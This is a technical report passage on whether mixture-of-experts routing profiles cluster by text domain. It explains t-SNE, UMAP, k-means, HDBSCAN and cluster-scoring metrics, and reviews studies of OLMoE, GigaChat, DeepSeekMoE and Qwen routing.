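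$q$ falls off slowly with distance because a plane has too little room for high-dimensional data. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but in a plane only three can. The slow decline lets t-SNE place moderately distant texts very far apart, which opens gaps between groups. Van der Maaten and Hinton also multiply every $p_{ij}$ by 4 during the first 50 steps, which pulls natural clusters into tight, widely separated clumps that can move past one another.

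The t-SNE perplexity should suit the size of the dataset. Van der Maaten and Hinton used 40 on datasets of hundreds or thousands of images. In a set of 80 texts split equally among four domains, each text has only 19 others from its own domain, so a perplexity of 40 forces its neighbourhood to include texts from other domains.

UMAP builds a network of neighbours and then lays it out in the plane. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, connect each text to its $n$ nearest neighbours and give each connection the weight

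$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij} - \rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance from text $i$ to its nearest neighbour and $\sigma_i$ makes the weights add up to $\log_2 n$. The nearest neighbour therefore always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. If two texts give their connection different weights $a$ and $b$, UMAP combines them into $a + b - ab$. The layout starts from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the network. Connected texts then attract each other, and randomly sampled pairs repel.

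In UMAP, a small number of neighbours, $n$, brings out fine detail, and a large number brings out the overall arrangement. The min-dist setting controls how tightly points can pack together, and McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially aesthetic. Islands in a plot may therefore look dense and compact because min-dist is low.

### What the gaps in a plot can mean

t-SNE and UMAP are much better at showing which texts are neighbours than at showing how different two groups are. Both adjust their scale around each text, which makes dense and sparse groups look more alike, so the size of a cluster in the plot is not a measure of its variety. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2025) considers them suitable for finding clusters and neighbours but not for judging distances between clusters, their density, or how separable the classes are.

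The width of a gap in a t-SNE plot can be misleading even when the groups are real. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE output unchanged. In the formula for $p_{j|i}$, the factor $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. A plot can therefore show perfectly separated clusters even when the clusters barely differ in the original data.

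Counting noise has nearly the same effect on activation profiles as such a constant. In OLMoE, under the assumptions of the previous section, noise adds about 7 on average to the squared distance between any two 32-token profiles. Suppose the squared distances without noise were 1 within a domain and 4 between domains, so that texts from different domains were twice as far apart as texts from the same domain. If noise added exactly 7 to each, the squared distances would be 8 and 11, and texts from different domains would be only 17% farther apart. t-SNE would produce the same plot in both cases. It may thus reveal groups that noise hides in a PCA plot, but it can't show how weakly separated they are.

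Real noise also varies from pair to pair, and t-SNE can magnify this variation. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equally spaced points and changed their squared distances by no more than about 1%. Different changes produced very different t-SNE plots. Adding a single point at the mean of two high-dimensional clusters also removed the visible separation between them. They also found that t-SNE tends to absorb distant outliers into the main clusters, although *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP* lists finding outliers as a suitable use. A legal text with corrupted characters could therefore look like an ordinary legal text.

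Bergam and colleagues constructed these examples deliberately, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. They also review earlier proofs that t-SNE separates sufficiently distinct clusters, but a clustered plot does not imply clustered data.

UMAP has similar problems. McInnes and colleagues warn that it can find structure in noise and advise care with fewer than 500 samples. Many sets of labelled prompts are far smaller than that. *Using UMAP for Clustering*, in the UMAP documentation, warns that UMAP can also split one cluster into several. In the comparisons in *EmbedOR* (2025), both UMAP and t-SNE stretched some short distances when applied to images of digits and of clothing.

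Researchers in single-cell genomics disagree about whether such plots are still useful. Chari and Pachter reduced several datasets to two dimensions and compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after. On average, fewer than 14 of the 30 stayed the same. They conclude that the plots are counter-productive even for exploration. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reply in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that a cell's new neighbours usually belong to the same type as the cell. In three datasets, neighbours in a t-SNE or UMAP plot predicted the cell's type with more than 90% accuracy, compared with less than 62% for a two-dimensional PCA plot.

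Lause and colleagues' reply makes a good case for using t-SNE and UMAP to look for possible groups of texts, but they agree with Chari and Pachter that quantitative analysis should not use two-dimensional coordinates. This also limits comparisons between plots. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) describes image patches as highly clustered by domain in its t-SNE plots and text as more diffuse, but only a score computed before projection could show how large that difference is.

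### Forming clusters with k-means and HDBSCAN

k-means requires the researcher to choose the number of clusters. It places that many centres among the profiles, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its texts, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The result depends on where the centres start, so software usually tries several starting positions and keeps the solution with the smallest total squared distance from texts to centres.

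In a domain test, the obvious number of clusters is the number of labelled domains. This makes the score easy to interpret but uses information from the labels. The alternative is to run k-means with, say, 2 to 15 clusters and choose the number that gives the most compact and well-separated clusters. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017) describes such ways of choosing the number as often subjective and hard to apply. It also notes that k-means assigns every point to a cluster, even if the data contain no clusters, and implicitly assumes that clusters are round.

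HDBSCAN looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones and can leave texts unclustered. It first finds each text's core distance, which is the distance to its $j$-th nearest neighbour for some chosen $j$. It then replaces the distance between texts $a$ and $b$ with the mutual reachability distance:

$$d^*(a, b) = \max\{\text{core}(a), \text{core}(b), d(a, b)\}$$

If two texts are 0.3 apart and have core distances of 0.2 and 0.5, their new distance is 0.5. This pushes isolated texts away from other texts, so they are less likely to link two clusters.

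The algorithm then links all texts and removes the links in order from longest to shortest, which splits the data into smaller and smaller groups. The researcher sets a minimum cluster size. When a split produces a group below that size, HDBSCAN treats its members as texts that have dropped out of the larger cluster. To choose among the remaining clusters, it gives each one a stability score, which the HDBSCAN documentation's *How HDBSCAN Works* defines as

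$$\sum_{t \in \text{cluster}} (\lambda_t - \lambda_{\text{birth}})$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 divided by distance, $\lambda_{\text{birth}}$ marks the point at which the cluster appears, and $\lambda_t$ the point at which text $t$ leaves it. HDBSCAN keeps a cluster if it is more stable than the clusters it splits into, and otherwise keeps the smaller ones. Texts outside the selected clusters count as noise.

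The number of clusters thus comes from the data, but it still depends on the minimum cluster size. With 20 texts per domain, a minimum of 25 rules out recovering the domains separately, while a minimum of 3 may treat three texts that are close by chance as a cluster. Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks*, used HDBSCAN to divide the layers of image models into experts. They tried minimum sizes from 0.05% to 1.5% of their sampled tokens and settled on 0.6% as a good trade-off between accuracy and computation. A domain test has no such outside criterion, and choosing the size that best reproduces the domains would use the labels that the test is supposed to recover.

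Some researchers run UMAP first and cluster its output. *GigaChat Family* (2025), which presents a set of Russian language models, uses UMAP and HDBSCAN on expert counts divided by text length. The UMAP documentation says that running UMAP first can improve density-based clustering but is somewhat controversial, because UMAP doesn't fully preserve density and may split one cluster into several. k-means is a poor choice for UMAP output because the clusters are often not round.

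It is safer to cluster the full profiles or their first few dozen principal components, and to use the two-dimensional plot only to display the result. HDBSCAN benefits most from PCA, because density is hard to estimate from 80 texts in 1,024 dimensions. But PCA may discard the difference between two domains, because it keeps only the directions with the most variance. In Chari and Pachter's data, even 50 components often failed to preserve a cell's nearest neighbours, although they kept the relations between cell types much better than two-dimensional plots did. Repeating the clustering on the full profiles shows whether PCA affects the result.

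### Scoring the clusters

The silhouette score measures how compact and separate a set of groups is. For text $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other texts in its group and $b_i$ its average distance to the texts in the nearest other group. The score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

and the overall score is the average over all texts. It ranges from −1 to 1, with values near 0 for groups that barely separate. Applied to the clusters, it measures how distinct they are without using any labels. Applied to the domain labels, it measures how well the domains separate.

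Noise lowers the silhouette score even when the domains differ. In the OLMoE example above, distances of 1 within domains and 2 between them give a score of 0.5, and adding the noise reduces it to 0.15. The score can rise again on a t-SNE or UMAP plot. Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores in two dimensions than in the original gene data, which they take as a sign that high-dimensional distances are a poor guide to cell types. Their result is also a reason not to report a plot's silhouette score as a property of the profiles.

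The adjusted Rand index compares clusters with labels by looking at pairs of texts. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of texts from domain $i$ in cluster $j$, $r_i$ the size of domain $i$, $c_j$ the size of cluster $j$, and $N$ the total number of texts. The number of pairs that share both a domain and a cluster is $P = \sum_{ij} \binom{n_{ij}}{2}$. Write $R = \sum_i \binom{r_i}{2}$ for the pairs that share a domain and $Q = \sum_j \binom{c_j}{2}$ for those that share a cluster. If the labels were shuffled at random, the expected value of $P$ would be $X = RQ/\binom{N}{2}$. The index is

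$$\text{ARI} = \frac{P - X}{\frac{1}{2}(R + Q) - X}$$

It equals 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random labels.

Suppose a researcher clusters 20 legal and 20 medical texts. One cluster contains 18 legal and 2 medical texts, and the other contains 2 legal and 18 medical texts. Matching each cluster to its majority domain gives 90% agreement. In terms of pairs, $P = 153 + 1 + 1 + 153 = 308$, while $R$ and $Q$ are both 380. There are 780 pairs in total, so $X = 380 \times 380 / 780 \approx 185.1$, and the index is

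$$\frac{308 - 185.1}{380 - 185.1} \approx 0.63$$

An adjusted Rand index of 0.63 can therefore describe a clustering that misplaces only one text in ten.

Normalised mutual information measures how much knowing a text's cluster reduces uncertainty about its domain. A common version divides the mutual information between clusters and domains by the average of their entropies:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(\text{domain}; \text{cluster})}{\frac{1}{2}\left[H(\text{domain}) + H(\text{cluster})\right]}$$

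In the example, both entropies are 1 bit and the mutual information is 0.53 bits, so the score is 0.53. The next table compares this score with those from other ways of clustering the same 40 texts.

| Clusters | Texts in their cluster's majority domain | Adjusted Rand index | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, split 18/2 and 2/18 | 90% | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Four of 10 texts, each from one domain | 100% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
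| Two, each with 10 texts from each domain | 50% | −0.03 | 0 |
| Forty of one text each | 100% | 0 | 0.32 |

The two scores rank the first two clusterings in opposite orders. The adjusted Rand index penalises splitting a domain more heavily than normalised mutual information does, even if the split reflects a real difference, such as that between contracts and court rulings within law. But normalised mutual information is 0.32 for forty clusters of one text each, which contain no grouping. Adjusted mutual information, which Lause and colleagues use, corrects for this by subtracting the value expected by chance.

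Researchers should state how they score the texts that HDBSCAN labels as noise. Excluding these texts can inflate the score, because they are often the hardest to place. A researcher who excludes them should report how many there are and also give the score with all noise texts counted as one extra cluster.

### Clustering compared with classification

A classifier trained on the labels can detect domain differences that are too small to shape the clusters. Suppose half the legal texts and half the medical texts are in French and the rest are in English. Language shifts the profiles by 4 units in one direction, domain shifts them by 1 unit in another, and random variation has a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction. With two clusters, k-means would separate French from English, so each cluster would contain ten texts from each domain, as in the third row of the table, and the adjusted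 Rand index would be −0.03. But a straight boundary halfway between the domains would classify about 99% of new texts correctly.

If the clustering score is low and classification accuracy is high, the routing carries domain information but varies more with something else. If both are high, domain is among the main sources of variation in routing between these texts.

Classification accuracy is meaningful only on texts the classifier has not seen. With more columns than texts, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Avinash has 80 prompts and 1,024 columns, and therefore uses five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts into five parts and tests a logistic regression on each part after training it on the other four.

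Everything the classifier learns from the data must come from the training part. Avinash computes the means and standard deviations for standardising the columns separately in each fold, and the same rule applies to choosing experts, layers or settings. Windows cut from one document must stay in the same fold, because otherwise the classifier can recognise a particular contract instead of legal text in general.

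With four equally common domains, guessing is right 25% of the time. On 80 test predictions, that figure would typically vary by about 5 points by chance, so an accuracy of 30% would be weak evidence and 60% would be strong evidence.

### The minimum to report

Because k-means, t-SNE and UMAP all involve random choices, researchers should run each with at least ten random seeds and report the spread of the scores to show whether a result depends on a lucky run. They should also vary the distance measure, the number of principal components and the number or minimum size of clusters, and report the full range of results to show whether the result depends on one particular setting. Lause and colleagues report the best adjusted mutual information over a range of HDBSCAN settings. This works for comparing plots that are all treated the same way, but the best score would be too optimistic as the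 only evidence that profiles match domains.

A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a match at least as good as the observed one. The researcher shuffles the domain labels among the texts, recomputes the score, and repeats this perhaps 999 times. The clusters stay fixed because they don't depend on the labels, but a classifier has to be retrained after each shuffle. In the example with the 18/2 and 2/18 split, only about one shuffle in two million would match the clusters that well. If the reported score is the best from several settings, the score for each shuffle should also be the best from those settings. Windows from the same document should keep a common label when the labels are shuffled.

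Avinash's permutation baseline shuffles the expert assignments within each layer, which destroys the structure of the routing. It therefore tests something different from shuffling the domain labels, which keeps the profiles intact and tests only their association with domains.

Resampling shows whether the clusters depend on a few texts. One can draw 80% of the texts at random, cluster them again, and use the adjusted Rand index to compare the new clusters with the original ones on those texts. Repeating this 100 times gives a distribution of scores. Drawing without replacement is safer than the usual bootstrap, which can select the same text several times. The copies would be at distance zero from one another, so HDBSCAN could group them into a false dense cluster.

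### Clustering experts instead of texts

Clustering the columns of the matrix groups experts whose use rises and falls together across texts. It can show, for example, that an expert in layer 3 and another in layer 11 are both used more on code. Correlation is the natural similarity measure, because Euclidean distance would mostly separate heavily used experts from rarely used ones.

Texts can form clear groups even if experts do not. In the first section's table of four domains and four experts, long texts would form one cluster per domain, but the expert columns do not form clusters. Experts 1 and 4 have exactly opposite patterns, as do experts 2 and 3, and every other pair has a correlation of zero.

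A group of experts does not necessarily correspond to a domain. The activations of two experts may rise and fall together because both experts process brackets, whatever the subject of the text.

To link experts to clusters of texts, *GigaChat Family* averages the profiles within each cluster and keeps the experts whose average is at least 3/E, which it describes as three times the expected level. But the profiles are counts divided by the number of tokens, so even use would give each expert k/E. The cutoff is therefore three times the even level only if k = 1, and it is below the even level if k is greater than 3. A high average also shows only that texts in the cluster use the expert often, and the expert may be just as active in other clusters.

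Testing whether an expert serves one coherent domain requires looking at the range of tokens it receives. Lasy and colleagues do this using features that sparse autoencoders find in hidden states. For each expert, they take the $n$ features that best predict when the router selects it, write a short description of each, and cluster the descriptions by meaning. The features should all fall into one cluster if the expert has a single domain, and spread over nearly $n$ clusters under superposed specialisation.

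## What clustering experiments have found

### Four kinds of prompt in OLMoE

Avinash's study of OLMoE comes closest to the test this report describes, although it does not use a clustering algorithm. Avinash used the instruction-tuned version of the model, which has extra training in answering requests. The 80 prompts were 20 programming tasks, 20 mathematics problems, 20 requests for stories and 20 factual questions, and the model generated 32 tokens in reply to each prompt. Avinash then compared the prompts' activation profiles using the layer-averaged cosine similarity described in the previous section.

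Pairs of prompts from the same category had an average similarity of 0.84 (standard deviation 0.09), compared with 0.62 (standard deviation 0.17) for pairs from different categories. Avinash reports a Cohen's d of 1.44, meaning that the averages are 1.44 pooled standard deviations apart. If both sets of similarities followed bell curves, a random same-category pair would be more alike than a random different-category pair about 88% of the time.

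The 80 prompts form 3,160 pairs, but these are far from independent because each prompt appears in 79 of them. The classifier's result is easier to interpret. Logistic regression correctly classified 74 of the 80 prompts (92.5%) when they were held out of training, while guessing would get about 20 right. Accuracy varied between the five test folds by 6.1 percentage points, or about one prompt in a fold of 16.

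The gap between categories was smallest in the early layers and largest around layer 13 of 16. Avinash suggests that early layers respond to vocabulary and local structure, while deeper layers reflect meaning. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary vocabulary and meaning separately, so it can't confirm the explanation.

In a PCA plot of the profiles, the stories lay well apart from the other prompts, and code and mathematics were partly adjacent. A t-SNE plot also showed four groups. Colours in such plots show the viewer the known categories, which a clustering algorithm would not have. Avinash did not test whether k-means would find the groups, but it might, because the similarities average at least 0.83 within each category and mostly between 0.58 and 0.64 across categories. With the rescaled distances of the previous section, this corresponds to a silhouette score of roughly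 0.3.

### What the two baselines rule out

Avinash's permutation baseline shuffles the experts but keeps the routing equally sparse, so sparsity alone can't explain a similarity above the baseline. The similarity could still come from a few experts that are active on every text, because shuffling destroys that pattern too.

Avinash's load-balancing baseline simulates random balanced routing, with as many selections in each layer as the real router made. Its average similarity fell between the two measured averages. Prompts from the same category had a higher average similarity than the baseline, so their routing must be skewed towards the same experts, which balancing alone would not produce.

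The low similarity across categories is harder to interpret because it could come from noise. Avinash treats it as further evidence of structure, since balancing alone would make such prompts more alike than they were. The simulation behind that claim picks experts independently for each token, but neighbouring tokens in real text often share experts, which makes short profiles noisier. Under even routing, the noise formula gives a similarity of 0.62 for texts of between 11 and 12 independent tokens, so two 32-token texts with identical routing tendencies could score 0.62 if they carried only that much independent information. The gap between same-category and mixed pairs is stronger evidence of structure, because this kind of noise should lower both averages.

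By the same formula, the ceiling for 32 tokens is 0.82 under even routing and higher under uneven routing. A within-category similarity of 0.84 is therefore close to the most that sampling noise allows at this length, and does not mean that the prompts' underlying routing differs by 16%.

Under the formula, random balanced routing would reach 0.84 at about 37 tokens, but Avinash's simulation stayed below 0.84. This suggests that the profiles cover little more than the 32 generated tokens, and so mostly describe how the model's answers begin.

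The openings of answers differ in form as well as subject. A reply to a programming task may start with a code block, and a story with a character's name. A router that responded only to brackets and indentation could separate those two categories without responding to the task itself. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from the sequence of expert selections alone, so routing clearly carries a lot of information about wording. Avinash's prompts do not provide the controls needed to separate wording from topic.

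Avinash acknowledges that the study covers one model and one modest set of prompts, and that it is correlational because it does not intervene on any expert. Avinash also does not claim that routing alone produces the model's behaviour on a task, or that such models have "strict modular cognition".

Avinash also argues that tasks with different hidden states must have different routing. This does not strictly follow, because two hidden states can differ in ways that leave every router score unchanged. Different routing is likely in practice, but confirming it requires measurement.

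### Unsorted texts in GigaChat

The developers of GigaChat ran the clustering step nine months before Avinash's paper. *GigaChat Family* describes their test on GigaChat-A3B-base, a model with 20 billion parameters and 64 routed experts per layer, using part of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. The team applied UMAP and HDBSCAN to the length-normalised profiles and found clusters that it identified as sports, cooking, biology and programming.

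This is better evidence than Avinash's in one respect. Articles about sports and cooking can both be ordinary prose, so formatting is less likely to explain the difference between them than the difference between code and stories. The different vocabularies of sports and cooking could still explain it.

However, the paper reports no score for how well the clusters match domains. Sports and cooking are not among the Pile's source labels, so the names presumably came from looking at the texts in each cluster. Naming a cluster after its most obvious theme does not show how many of its texts fit that theme, or how many texts on the same theme ended up in other clusters. The paper also gives no results for other settings or for texts of equal length.

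After the clustering, the team adjusted the router to favour a cluster's most heavily used experts while the model generated text. Favouring the sports experts led to text about sports, and the other domains gave similar results. This suggests that the chosen experts help to produce text on a subject as well as receiving it. A comparison with equally heavily used experts from other clusters would strengthen this evidence. The team warns that the method may damage the model's general language modelling ability.

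### Routing weights as text embeddings

In 2024, Li and Zhou clustered texts by their routing, using the last token's softmax weights from all layers instead of counts. They describe DeepSeekMoE-16B as having 28 layers of 64 experts, which gives a vector of 1,792 numbers per text. They compared this vector with a common text embedding, the last token's hidden state in the final layer.

k-means produced quite different clusters from the two vectors. The adjusted mutual information between the two clusterings was only 0.29, and 45.5% of the texts fell into matching clusters. Li and Zhou then used BERTopic, a tool that describes topics by their characteristic words, to draw word clouds for three clusters from each method. They conclude that the two methods emphasise different topics and that routing weights capture a text's underlying themes. But this comparison involves no topic labels. It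 shows that the clusterings disagree, without showing which of them follows topics more closely.

Li and Zhou's benchmark results do answer that question. They clustered online discussion posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection and medical preprints from medRxiv. The labels are each post's newsgroup and each preprint's subject category. The next table gives the V-measure, the version of normalised mutual information described in the previous section, multiplied by 100. "Combined" means they added the similarities from the two vectors, with an adjustable weight on the routing part. For the prompted rows, they instructed the model to express the text's meaning in one word.

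| Model | Prompt | Newsgroups: hidden state | Newsgroups: routing | Newsgroups: combined | medRxiv: hidden state | medRxiv: routing | medRxiv: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | No | 25.6 | 15.3 | 31.4 | 26.1 | 19.7 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | Yes | 27.0 | 21.9 | 35.8 | 22.3 | 18.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | No | 26.1 | 9.7 | 32.1 | 22.5 | 11.4 | 30.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Yes | 34.0 | 16.9 | 42.1 | 25.0 | 16.5 | 34.6 |
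| OLMoE | No | 21.1 | 17.1 | 27.6 | 26.5 | 18.2 | 33.8 |
| OLMoE | Yes | 39.0 | 22.1 | 38.6 | 26.7 | 17.7 | 34.3 |

Routing weights matched the labels less well than hidden states in all twelve comparisons, with a best score of 22.1. Of these three models, Qwen1.5-MoE had the weakest routing scores on both collections. The routing scores are compatible with Avinash's high accuracy, because newsgroups and medical specialties are much finer categories than code and stories. But they suggest that clusters of routing vectors follow fine-grained topics only loosely.

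Even so, the combination beat the hidden state alone in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Routing weights must therefore contain information about topic that is missing from the final hidden state or hard to extract from it. This information may come from earlier layers, since only the routing vector includes them.

Li and Zhou also tested how much routing weights and hidden states depend on the prompt. They placed sentences in nine prompts that asked about things like meaning, style and sentiment, and ranked 6,216 sentence pairs by similarity under each. The average rank correlation between prompts was 0.63 for routing weights and 0.52 for hidden states. Routing therefore depended less on the question asked about a sentence, which is useful for measuring the sentence's subject. The correlation between routing weights and hidden states was 0.51, almost as high as the correlation between hidden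 states under different prompts, though Li and Zhou take it as a sign that routing weights and hidden states capture largely unrelated aspects of the text.

These results come from one token per text, so they don't settle how well profiles of whole texts would cluster.

### Steps of reasoning

Tsao, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?*, applied similar methods to the individual steps in chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They used only mathematical problems and treated each line of reasoning as one step. They tested Phi-3.5-MoE, which has 16 experts per layer, Gemma-4-27B-A4B, which has 128, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 256. For each step, they recorded as a binary vector which experts the model used at least once in a selected group of layers. They reduced the vectors to 50 principal components and plotted them with t-SNE.

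In Phi-3.5-MoE and Gemma-4, the plots changed smoothly from early to late steps. In Qwen3.5, the early steps, in which the model set up the problem, formed one isolated cluster, and the final answers formed another. The remaining steps were scattered between them. Steps that performed the same operation, such as multiplication, did not cluster together in Qwen3.5.

Step length may explain part of this pattern, because longer steps have more ones in their binary vectors. If tokens were routed evenly and independently, a 5-token step in Qwen3.5 would use about 38 of the 256 experts in a layer, and a 20-token step about 120. Tsao and colleagues attribute the two isolated clusters to steps that use the fewest experts. Dividing each expert's activation count by the number of tokens in the step would show whether these steps also favour different experts.

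Tsao and colleagues compared expert sets directly and found a pattern that the t-SNE plot of Qwen3.5 did not show. They used keywords to sort the steps by operation, then measured the Jaccard similarity between the expert sets of steps from different problems. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, average similarity was higher for pairs of steps with the same operation than for pairs of one arithmetic and one non-arithmetic step, by about 0.02 to 0.10. For Qwen3.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the averages were 0.33 for same-operation pairs and 0.26 for mixed pairs.

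This result shows that labels can reveal a difference that an unlabelled plot misses, but it is weaker evidence for Tsao and colleagues' claim that routing encodes the operation. The mixed pairs contrast calculation with explanation, so the result doesn't show that addition and multiplication use different experts. Jaccard similarity also rises with step length, because larger sets overlap more by chance.

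Shared wording is another possible cause, since steps with the same keywords share some tokens. The closest match in Phi-3.5-MoE, with a similarity of 0.947, is between a step about the time someone spends on something and a step about a probability. Both begin "Step 4: Calculate the", so the similarity could come from this wording rather than from the arithmetic.

Tsao and colleagues attribute the scatter in Qwen3.5 to redundancy, because the router can choose different experts for the same operation if many of them do the same job. They describe each expert by how its selections divide among four types of step and ten stages of the reasoning, and find an average similarity of 0.91 between experts in the same layer. But experts that all receive a typical mix of tokens would look alike on this measure even if they computed very different things.

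Removing experts is a more direct test. When Tsao and colleagues switched off about 10% of the experts, chosen for their similarity to other experts, accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 93.6% to 91.9%. When they switched off 20%, accuracy fell to 75.7%, so the experts in the larger group were not all interchangeable.

The study shows that routing can vary systematically within a domain, but because every problem was mathematical, it cannot show whether routing separates mathematics from other domains. If one domain's profiles came mostly from the beginnings of answers and another's from the ends, the clusters might reflect the stage of the answer rather than the domain.

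### Pooled domains in larger models

Other studies of models with 128 or more experts compare domains by pooling many texts from each. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compares 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text with 500,000 tokens of code in a 35-billion-parameter model with 256 experts per layer. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two was 0.258 in natural-logarithm units, or 0.37 on the 0-to-1 scale used in the previous section. The divergence rose from 0.19 in the first layer to 0.49 in the last. The 64 most-used experts for each kind of text overlapped by 16%, compared with 25% for random sets.

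Sampling noise can't explain a difference this large, because each expert had nearly 16,000 expected selections per domain. In a typical layer, every expert was active on both kinds of text, so the difference didn't come from leaving much of the network idle. The load can therefore be spread fairly evenly across experts even when each expert's share changes a lot between domains. However, two pooled profiles don't show how much individual documents vary, so we can't tell from them how often a single document's profile would reveal its domain.

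Code and encyclopaedia articles are also easy to tell apart. *EMO* (2026) compares a wider range of domains by averaging router activations within each document and then across the documents of a domain. In a standard mixture-of-experts model, the similarities between domains were diffuse and did not closely match which domains people consider related. The match was better in EMO, a model whose training encourages groups of experts to work as modules. Routing that separates very different kinds of text may therefore reflect little of how subjects relate to one another.

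The choice of labels matters in larger models too. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has 128 experts per layer, the *DBES* benchmark shows that two sets of coding tasks have different preferred experts. A clustering algorithm might reasonably separate them, which would lower its adjusted Rand index if both sets were labelled as coding.

*The Illusion of Specialization* reports an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.87 between the sets of leading experts for different domains in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, although the similarity fell as low as 0.53 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. This overlap is a good reason to doubt that each domain has its own experts, but much weaker evidence that routing carries no domain information, because the sets don't show how often the model uses each expert. For example, the sets for the four domains in the first section's table would have a similarity of 1,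 even though the domains are distinguishable.

*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* measures how often a token's nearest neighbours in hidden-state space share its label, a score that doesn't depend on a projection. For text in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Kimi-VL, neighbours shared a part of speech more often than a source dataset, while image patches matched best by dataset.

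Grammar can be the main influence on how individual tokens are routed and still matter less when comparing whole texts, because most texts contain a similar mix of nouns, verbs and punctuation. Suppose an expert handles 12.5% of the tokens in most texts but 16% in legal ones. This difference is almost impossible to detect from a single token. Over 1,000 independent tokens, the 3.5-point gap is more than three times the typical sampling error, and a profile combines many such experts.

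### How far the evidence goes

Together, the studies are strong evidence that routing carries domain information when the domains are broad and the texts differ visibly. Avinash's classifier shows this for individual prompts, and the divergence between Wikipedia and code is large in a model with four times as many experts per layer. Wang and colleagues found that texts from different datasets tend to have less similar hidden states, and that similarity in hidden states strongly correlates with similarity in expert use.

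The evidence that routing reflects subject matter is much weaker. Task, wording and format changed together in Avinash's prompts, as they do in any comparison between code and prose. GigaChat's sports and cooking clusters are the best sign that subject influences routing within ordinary prose, but they were not scored. Li and Zhou scored their clusters against topic labels and found a modest match, but hidden states always matched the labels better.

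None of these studies runs the whole test on complete texts, which would mean clustering length-normalised counts without labels and then scoring the clusters against known domains. Avinash used labels but did not run a clustering algorithm, GigaChat's developers produced clusters but did not score them, and Li and Zhou based their scores on the last token's weights. The size of the domain effect in clusters of whole-text profiles is therefore still unknown, especially for models with hundreds of experts per layer.

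## Checking that clusters reflect topic

Court rulings are similar in vocabulary, sentence structure and length, and any of these similarities could make their activation profiles cluster even if the router did not respond to law itself. *What Gets Activated* (2026), a study of experts that favour particular domains, notes that some of its datasets share linguistic or task structure.

The table lists the likeliest causes of domain-shaped clusters other than topic, with a control for each and the result that would implicate it.

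| Possible cause | Control | Sign that it produced the clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Subtract the routing that each text's tokens predict, or count only tokens that occur in every domain | The clusters disappear, or clusters of plain word counts match the labels equally well |
| Syntax | Reweight the tokens so that every text has the same mix of parts of speech | The match with the labels drops sharply |
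| Language | Use one language, or translations of the same texts | Texts cluster with others in their language, not with their own translations |
| Task format | Include every format in every domain | Legal and medical exam questions cluster together |
| Length | Cut all texts into windows of equal length | The clusters separate long texts from short ones and vanish after cutting |
| Chat template | Run the texts with and without the template | The clusters change when the template goes |
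| Position in the answer | Count the same span of tokens in every answer | Openings from several domains cluster together, apart from endings |

Language, length and template are easy to hold constant when collecting texts. Format and vocabulary are harder to control because they vary with subject. Case law is rarely written as dialogue, and articles about medicine almost always use medical words.

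### Crossing topic with format

Suppose a corpus contains 20 exam questions, 20 dialogues and 20 encyclopaedia passages on each of two subjects, medicine and law, all cut to the same length. Both subjects then have the same mix of formats, so a difference in format cannot be mistaken for a difference in topic. No study appears to have clustered activation profiles from a corpus like this, so what follows is reasoning about how it would work, with invented numbers.

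The first step is to compare how much of the variation between profiles comes from topic and how much from format. Let there be $D$ topics, $F$ formats and $n$ texts for each combination. If $\bar{x}$ is the average of all profiles, $\bar{x}_d$ the average for topic $d$ and $\bar{x}_f$ the average for format $f$, the two amounts are

$$SS_{\text{topic}} = nF \sum_{d=1}^{D} \lVert \bar{x}_d - \bar{x} \rVert^2, \qquad SS_{\text{format}} = nD \sum_{f=1}^{F} \lVert \bar{x}_f - \bar{x} \rVert^2$$

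The interaction measures how much the effect of topic changes from one format to another. The remainder is variation between texts with the same topic and format. With equal numbers of texts in each combination, the amounts for topic, format, interaction and remainder add up to the total squared distance of the profiles from their average.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share of total | Expected if it had no effect |
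|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 120 | 7% | 9.5 |
| Format | 480 | 28% | 18.9 |
| Interaction | 60 | 3% | 18.9 |
| Texts of the same topic and format | 1,080 | 62% | – |

Averages of noisy profiles always differ a little, and the last column allows for this. The allowance is 1,080 divided by 114 (the 120 texts minus the six combinations), multiplied by one for topic and by two for format and for the interaction. Once these amounts are subtracted, format accounts for about four times as much variation as topic.

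With three clusters, k-means might reproduce the formats exactly and miss the topics, even though the topic effect is nearly 13 times what noise alone would produce. To test that effect, the researcher can shuffle the topic labels within each format and recompute the topic sum of squares. Clustering each format separately would remove the differences between formats and might reveal the topics.

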